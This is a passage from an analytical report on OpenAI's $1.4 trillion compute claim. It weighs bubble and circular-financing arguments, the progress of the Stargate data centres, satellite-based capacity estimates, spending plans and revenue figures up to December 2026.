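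A gap of that size wasn't obviously impossible to fill. At OpenAI's $500 billion valuation in late 2025, raising $207 billion by selling new shares would have given the buyers about 29% of the company. HSBC thought borrowing might be the hardest route, since Oracle and Meta had just borrowed heavily and lenders were getting nervous. OpenAI's own later projections were similar. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that a July 2026 presentation to investors projected $278 billion of cash burn, even though OpenAI had by then forecast more revenue for 2030 than either bank.

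### Arguments that AI was a bubble

The gap between OpenAI's revenue and its spending plans became one of the main arguments of people who thought AI investment was a bubble. Altman had partly agreed with them in August 2025, when he said that "investors as a whole are overexcited about AI", but also that AI was the most important thing to happen in a very long time (Roytburg 2025, in Fortune).

The Decoder quoted Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm D.A. Davidson, as saying that OpenAI was "in no position to make any of these commitments". The technology writer Ed Zitron went further and wrote that there was "quite literally not enough money" to build what OpenAI had promised. When Zitron asked Luria about this in *OpenAI Needs A Trillion Dollars In The Next Four Years*, Luria agreed that there wasn't enough capital for all of it, but thought there was enough to keep going "at least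 a little while longer". Zitron was still calling AI a bubble in December 2026, in *The Rot-Bomb Bubble*.

OpenAI's best reply came from its finance chief, Sarah Friar, who wrote in January 2026 that annualized revenue had grown from $6 billion in 2024 to more than $20 billion in 2025, while computing capacity had grown from 0.6 to 1.9 gigawatts. That is about $10 billion of revenue per gigawatt in both years. At the 2025 ratio, 30 gigawatts would correspond to roughly $315 billion a year, which is within "hundreds of billions".

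Two years of data can't show that capacity causes revenue, because the two would also rise together if OpenAI bought more computing whenever sales went up. The larger problem is that renting a gigawatt at Oracle's price costs more than $10 billion a year, so at the 2025 ratio OpenAI would lose money on each one even before paying its employees. It has to earn considerably more from a gigawatt than it did in 2025. Newer chips should help, but competition could push down the price of computing.

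### Suppliers that fund their customer

In circular financing, a supplier funds a customer that uses the money to buy from the supplier. The supplier's sales can then overstate demand, because the supplier has paid for some of them itself. Zitron raised this problem when Nvidia announced its plan to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would fill data centres with Nvidia's chips.

People often compare this with the telecoms boom around 2000. Equipment makers such as Lucent lent money to young telephone and internet companies, which spent it on the makers' equipment. When many of those customers went bankrupt, the makers lost both the loans and the future sales.

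The Nvidia plan differed in that Nvidia was to buy shares, leaving OpenAI no loan to repay or default on, and its money would have covered only a fraction of the purchases. Bank of America analyst Vivek Arya thought the deal could bring Nvidia as much as $500 billion in revenue, five times its planned investment. The fraction became smaller when Nvidia's investment shrank to $30 billion.

OpenAI also has real customers. You and Bye calculated that people and companies were paying OpenAI and Anthropic a combined total of almost $10 billion a month by August 2026. No supplier can create that much demand by investing in its own customers. But the comparison with Lucent became somewhat stronger that month, when Nvidia finalised its guarantee for one of OpenAI's planned sites, taking on a risk much like a lender's.

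### Chips that lose value

The investor Michael Burry, known for betting against American mortgages before the 2008 crash, argued in November 2025 that big technology companies were understating their costs by overestimating how long AI chips would stay useful. Nvidia replied that customers spread the cost of its chips over four to six years because the chips lasted that long, and that chips it had released in 2020 were still heavily used.

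Bernstein estimated that a rack of Nvidia chips and the infrastructure around it cost $5.9 million, of which $3.4 million was computing hardware. At that proportion, hardware would account for about $20 billion of a total cost of $35 billion per gigawatt. Spread over five years, that is $4 billion a year, and over three years it is $6.7 billion. For 30 gigawatts, the difference is about $80 billion a year.

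When OpenAI rents computing, the supplier owns the chips and bears the loss if they are worth little at the end of the contract. But if OpenAI has agreed to a fixed price for five years, it may still be paying 2027 prices in 2031, when competitors can rent newer chips that do the same work for less. A shortage of computing protects OpenAI, because customers then pay well even for computing on old chips. Altman's case for building early depended on such a shortage lasting.

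### Suppliers and lenders with one big customer

Bernstein analyst Stacy Rasgon wrote in October 2025 that Altman had the power to "crash the global economy for a decade" or lead everyone to the promised land. The fear was that other companies had borrowed money based on OpenAI's promises. In November, Fortune (2025) described $96 billion of debt linked to OpenAI's partners and a growing dependence on one loss-making startup.

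Matt Calkins, chief executive of the software company Appian, gave Quartz the main reason not to panic, which was that most AI spending came from a few firms that "can afford to lose the money". HSBC also noted that most large cloud companies had paid for their data centres from their own cash flow. Oracle was an exception, and it held OpenAI's largest contract.

Altman answered that other companies would carry on if OpenAI failed. A supplier could then try to rent OpenAI's data centres to a competitor. Anthropic's run rate had reportedly reached $65 billion by the end of July 2026, so there was at least one plausible tenant. This would work if OpenAI lost its customers to rivals, but not if overall demand for AI fell short of expectations, because competitors would be cutting back too.

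By late 2026 investors were demanding higher returns for taking these risks. The chip-rental company CoreWeave paid about 7% interest on most of its debt, because customers with top credit ratings backed it, but buyers of its ordinary bonds wanted returns of 15% to 16%, according to *The Perilous State of the AI Trade* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026). On $10 billion of borrowing, the difference would add at least $800 million a year in interest, which a supplier must take out of its profits or add to its customers' rent. On 4 December Oracle's shares fell more than 9%, to half their value at the start of the year, after a report that OpenAI's revenue growth had fallen short of expectations, according to Taiwan's Liberty Times (2026). *OpenAI's $50B Revenue Plateau Sparks Selloff Across Nvidia* (Prior, 2026) reported that shares in Nvidia and Broadcom also fell in the selloff.

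### Risk to taxpayers

In a January 2026 letter, Senator Elizabeth Warren said she feared the government would have to rescue OpenAI if enough companies depended on it. She accused the company of laying the groundwork for government guarantees, "the classic strategy of privatizing profits and socializing losses", in the words published by her office. She cited Friar's remark about a "backstop" and a March 2025 letter in which OpenAI had asked the White House for tax credits, loans and other support for companies building AI infrastructure.

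The losses she cited make OpenAI look somewhat weaker than it was. She gave $13.5 billion for the first half of 2025 and an estimated $11.5 billion for the third quarter, a total of $25 billion in nine months. OpenAI's operating loss for the whole year was $20.9 billion, so her figures probably include non-cash accounting charges linked to the company's restructuring. Even so, the operating loss exceeded the year's revenue, which was good reason to ask who would pay for the commitments.

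Sacks and Altman gave assurances against a bailout in November, but these do not bind a future government. Calkins suspected that Altman was trying to make OpenAI too big to fail by striking deals with so many partners that none of them would want it to collapse.

Warren called tax credits and loan guarantees "important tools" for critical industries, but opposed using them in ways that left taxpayers with the risk while executives and investors took the gains.

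## What has been built, spent and earned since

OpenAI ended 2025 with about 1.9 gigawatts of running capacity, roughly 6% of the 30 gigawatts Altman had announced two months earlier. It had 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, according to company figures collected in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026).

OpenAI's reported cloud spending also supports the 1.9-gigawatt figure. Epoch AI's researchers calculated that this much power could run the equivalent of 1.74 million Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. They also calculated that the $16.3 billion OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 could have rented the equivalent of 1.64 million. Both figures probably exclude the computing that Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could add as much as a quarter.

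OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a total for its computing capacity in 2026, but its spending allows a rough estimate. Epoch AI reported that Brockman testified the company would spend $50 billion on computing in 2026. The $16.3 billion it spent in 2025 paid for an average of perhaps 1.25 gigawatts, or about $13 billion per gigawatt per year, which is also the price in the Oracle contract. At that price, $50 billion would cover an average of 3.8 gigawatts in 2026, which implies between 5 and 6 gigawatts by December. The true figure could well be lower, because some of the money may have gone on deposits or on equipment that isn't running yet.

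In April 2026 OpenAI told investors in a memo that it expected to reach the "low-double-digit range" of gigawatts within a year and 30 gigawatts by 2030, according to Quartz (2026). Growing from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to 30 five years later would take growth of about 74% a year. That is slower than in the two previous years, when OpenAI's capacity tripled annually, but the amounts added would be much larger. At that constant rate, the last year alone would add almost 13 gigawatts, nearly seven times OpenAI's total capacity at the end of 2025.

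### Estimating capacity from satellite images

Epoch AI checks progress at individual sites by buying satellite images and reading building and air-quality permits, according to its *Methodology*. AI chips give off so much heat that the cooling equipment usually stands outside or on the roof, where a satellite can photograph it. The researchers identify the type of cooler, count the units and their fans, and estimate how much heat the equipment can remove. From that they calculate the IT power, which is the power available to the computers. They then multiply by about 1.2 to 1.4 to get the total facility power, which also covers cooling and lighting.

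The researchers expect their estimates of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. A site they estimate at 1 gigawatt could therefore easily be 0.7 or 1.4 gigawatts. Their estimates are more accurate when a company discloses how many chips it has installed, as the developer Crusoe did for Abilene.

Each of the eight buildings at Abilene has 103 megawatts of IT power and about 147 megawatts of total facility power, so the campus is 0.8 or 1.2 gigawatts depending on which is counted. Epoch AI thinks the 1.9 gigawatts OpenAI had at the end of 2025 is probably IT power. If Altman's 30 gigawatts was total facility power, it would equal about 21 gigawatts of IT power at Abilene's ratio, and OpenAI would have had 9% of that.

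### Abilene and the other Stargate sites

Abilene is the only Stargate site in the United States that Epoch AI has found running. Two of its buildings were working by the end of 2025. In September 2026 Oracle, which owns the chips, told investors that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the site at its full 824 megawatts from 1 November, but nobody has confirmed that the last two buildings are finished. Epoch AI assumed that they would take as long as an earlier one had.

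That assumption may be a little optimistic. Epoch AI estimated that the third and fourth buildings were running by 23 May, but Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More* cited a Crusoe press release as evidence that they were not yet online in June. The permits had given March as the completion date.

The table combines the plans in Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (April 2026) with later observations where they exist. Planned capacity is total facility power.

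| Site | Planned capacity | Expected completion | Latest observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | 2026 | Six of eight buildings delivered by September 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | Late 2028 | First building partly roofed in April |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | Late 2028 | Structural work under way in June |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Late 2028 | Steel frame and roof going up on the first building |
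| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | Late 2028 | Two buildings about half roofed |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | Late 2028 | Foundation work in March |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Unknown | Some cleared land in February |

These sites add up to more than 9 gigawatts, but most of that is due at the end of 2028. OpenAI's forecast of low double-digit gigawatts in 2027 must depend heavily on data centres outside the table, such as those of Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave. Epoch AI's database can't rule that out, since Epoch estimates that it covers only about 46% of the world's AI computing capacity.

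Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects 1.75 gigawatts of IT power at the New Mexico campus by the end of 2028, a year after the date on a construction permit, which the researchers thought was too early. The campus is to generate its own electricity with fuel cells that run on gas. In March 2026 the state's land office blocked a pipeline that would have supplied the campus, and Cleanview warned that a longer federal permitting process could delay the project by years.

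On-site power was supposed to save time, because a new grid connection can take years. It did for the first two buildings at Abilene, which Crusoe finished in 12 months, faster than any other project Cleanview had measured. But the site went offline for days at a time in its first winter because of problems with power and cooling equipment. Crusoe's chief executive put the cost of its data centres at $19.2 billion per gigawatt including the gas plants, compared with a typical $9 billion to $11 billion for a building without chips. Meanwhile, Amazon built a grid-powered site for Anthropic in Indiana that passed 1 gigawatt in March 2026.

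### Contracts added and projects dropped

OpenAI has signed contracts much faster than its partners have built capacity. On 29 April 2026, it announced in *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* that it had contracts for 10 gigawatts of American capacity. Abilene had only about 0.2 gigawatts running at the time. OpenAI had signed for 3 of the 10 gigawatts in the previous 90 days, including 2 from Amazon, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal*.

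OpenAI had also given up a planned expansion of Abilene from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts, paused a project in the United Kingdom because of high energy costs, and dropped a site in Norway. Microsoft took the extra 900 megawatts at Abilene, and OpenAI said it would direct its own planned capacity to other locations. The developer could withstand losing OpenAI as long as another company wanted the space.

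The largest addition came in August, when OpenAI signed a 20-year lease on a campus in Pike County, Ohio, that SB Energy will build and own. OpenAI can take up to roughly 8 gigawatts of computing capacity there, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Will Back First Phase of OpenAI Project* (2026). *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* (Deutscher, 2026) reported that the first 800 megawatts should arrive in 2028 and that construction should last through 2032. Much of the campus will therefore probably be finished too late to count towards 30 gigawatts by 2030.

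Nvidia is guaranteeing the first 4.25 gigawatts. It will reportedly cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and nobody else rents the site. If SB Energy then has to sell, Nvidia will make up any loss in value, up to $105 billion. Nvidia would pay nothing if OpenAI kept paying the rent. The arrangement is close to the "backstop" Friar described a year earlier, but with a supplier as guarantor instead of the government. It suggests that SB Energy or its lenders did not want to rely on OpenAI's promise alone.

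If the April total did not already include Ohio, OpenAI now has up to about 18 gigawatts under contract in the United States. Two other projects could raise the figure:

- Project Camellia in Georgia has an agreement for 3.2 gigawatts of electricity, which the utility would deliver between 2028 and 2032. The data centre still needs permits and financing.
- TensorWave, a company that rents out AMD chips, agreed in November to supply 457 megawatts over six years, as Dina (2026) reported in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*. Some or all of this may count towards the 6 gigawatts in OpenAI's earlier deal with AMD.

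Local politics became a bigger obstacle in November 2026, when candidates who wanted to restrict data centres won midterm races in Texas, Georgia and Ohio. OpenAI executives discussed whether to revise their 2027 capacity expectations, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Radar Digital's *OpenAI weighs reviewing data center plans for 2027* (2026). They had announced no cuts. Two days later Friar told CNBC that the expansion would go ahead, according to Reuters' *OpenAI To Press Ahead With Data-Center Expansion Despite Midterm Sweep* (2026). OpenAI also promised to pay the full energy and infrastructure costs of future campuses it owns and operates. This may win over some neighbours, but it will make those campuses more expensive.

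### Three spending plans

OpenAI has given investors at least three figures for its compute spending plan since Altman's claim.

| When OpenAI gave the figure | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | About $600 billion | Compute, to 2030 |
| July 2026 | $750 billion | Compute, to 2030 |
| July 2026, in a private presentation | About $856 billion | Compute and infrastructure, 2026 to 2030 |

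Hess (2026) reported in *OpenAI compute spending to reportedly rise from US$600B to US$750B* that OpenAI had raised its February figure by a quarter within five months, although that figure had looked like a retreat from $1.4 trillion. The Financial Times reported the $856 billion figure in September. Stan cautioned that some of the increase since February might come from counting "infrastructure", which could include things the earlier figure left out. That might also explain why OpenAI had two different totals in the same month.

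None of these figures directly replaces the $1.4 trillion, because they stop in 2030 and Altman's eight years run to late 2033. They are also forecasts of spending, whether or not OpenAI has signed a contract for it, while Altman was describing commitments.

Both the lowest and the highest of the three plans are compatible with $1.4 trillion over eight years, depending on how OpenAI spreads the spending. If it spent the same amount every year, $175 billion, the first five years would cost $875 billion, close to the $856 billion plan. But its spending won't be even. The $50 billion that Brockman expected for 2026 is less than a third of that average. If spending rose steadily, as in the earlier illustration, the first five years would cost $585 billion, close to the February plan.

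The $1.4 trillion is harder to reconcile with 30 gigawatts by 2030. If OpenAI's capacity grew by the same percentage each year, from 1.9 to 30 gigawatts over the five years, and it rented all of it at Oracle's $13 billion per gigawatt a year, the rent to the end of 2030 would be about $660 billion, well within the July plans. After that, 30 gigawatts would cost $390 billion a year, and the total would reach about $1.8 trillion by the end of 2033. Either computing will have to get cheaper, or the capacity will have to arrive later than OpenAI told its investors.

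Epoch AI assumes that a data centre costs $38 billion to build per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networks. At that price, 30 gigawatts would cost about $1.1 trillion, which leaves roughly $260 billion of Altman's total for electricity, upkeep and profits.

### Revenue and cash

According to Friar, as reported in SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reveals its data center capacity tripled to 1.9GW in 2025* (2026), OpenAI met Altman's forecast of more than $20 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2025. *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026) reports that the company spent $34 billion that year and took in $13 billion in revenue, beating its internal target of $10 billion.

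OpenAI's revenue grew for most of 2026 and then leveled off, at least temporarily. The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026) reports that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. This was about 20% below what the company had expected, which implies a target of around $62 billion. The newspaper's anonymous sources attributed at least part of the shortfall to a poor reception for GPT-6.2, OpenAI's latest model.

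OpenAI replied that its business was "increasingly diversified", that advertising was growing rapidly, and that annualized revenue from business customers had doubled in the third quarter (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*). That quarter ended in September, just as the flat period began, so the reply doesn't contradict the report.

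Annualized revenue has no standard definition. A company can calculate it by scaling up revenue from a quarter, a month or even a single day, and OpenAI declined to tell Forlini which it used. Over only two months, a change of method or one unusually good September could make steady growth look like a plateau.

Even so, annualized revenue of $50 billion is well ahead of what Altman's forecast required. OpenAI now needs to grow only about 41% a year to reach $200 billion, the low end of that forecast, by the end of 2030. But the July presentation gave investors a much higher forecast of $350 billion in revenue in 2030, up from about $36 billion in 2026, which takes growth of about 77% a year. Annualized revenue stayed at $50 billion for two months, when growth at that rate would have raised it to $55 billion.

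OpenAI has built its spending plan around the higher forecast. If revenue grew by the same percentage each year from $36 billion to $350 billion, it would total about $760 billion over the five years. The presentation also forecast $278 billion of cash burn, down from about $305 billion in a May forecast. Together, these figures imply spending of a little over $1 trillion, of which $856 billion would go to computing and infrastructure. If revenue grew by 58% a year instead, it would reach $224 billion in 2030, which would still be consistent with Altman's prediction. But five-year revenue would be about $210 billion lower, and OpenAI would have to raise that money, cut its plans or leave more of the building to partners, who already finance much of it.

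OpenAI has enough cash for now. It raised $122 billion earlier in 2026, and a person familiar with its finances told Forlini that it had $130 billion on its balance sheet. The company expects to burn $45 billion in 2026, more than it had planned, and at that rate the money would last almost three years. But the July forecast implies that it will burn about $233 billion between 2027 and 2030, roughly $100 billion more than it has.

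Raising the rest may be getting harder. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI was struggling to complete a $20 billion funding round even after lowering the amount and valuation it wanted. OpenAI plans to go public in 2027, which could raise far more if growth has resumed by then.

The new figures also provide a check on Friar's case for building. If OpenAI has 5 to 6 gigawatts running, $50 billion in revenue is $8 billion to $10 billion per gigawatt, slightly less than at the end of 2025. The capacity estimate is too rough to prove a decline, but revenue per gigawatt shows no sign yet of the improvement OpenAI needs.

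### The claim and the latest figures

| Part of the claim | Measure | Deadline | Latest reading, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 GW of capacity | Running capacity | 2030, from the April 2026 investor memo | 1.9 GW at the end of 2025; perhaps 5 to 6 GW a year later, estimated from spending |
| 30 GW of commitments | Contracted capacity | None; Altman described it as already committed | 10 GW in the US in April 2026, plus up to about 8 GW in Ohio |
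| $1.4 trillion of commitments | Signed computing contracts | Late 2033 | About $730 billion in one outside count |
| $1.4 trillion of commitments | Planned spending | Late 2033; the plans stop at 2030 | $750 billion for compute, or $856 billion with infrastructure |
| $1.4 trillion of commitments | Money spent on computing | Late 2033 | About $50 billion expected in 2026 |
| More than $20 billion of annualized revenue | OpenAI's own figure | End of 2025 | Met |
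| "Hundreds of billions" of revenue | Annualized revenue | 2030 | About $50 billion, flat for two months |
| Ability to raise capital | Cash and cash burn | None | About $130 billion held; $45 billion of burn expected in 2026 |
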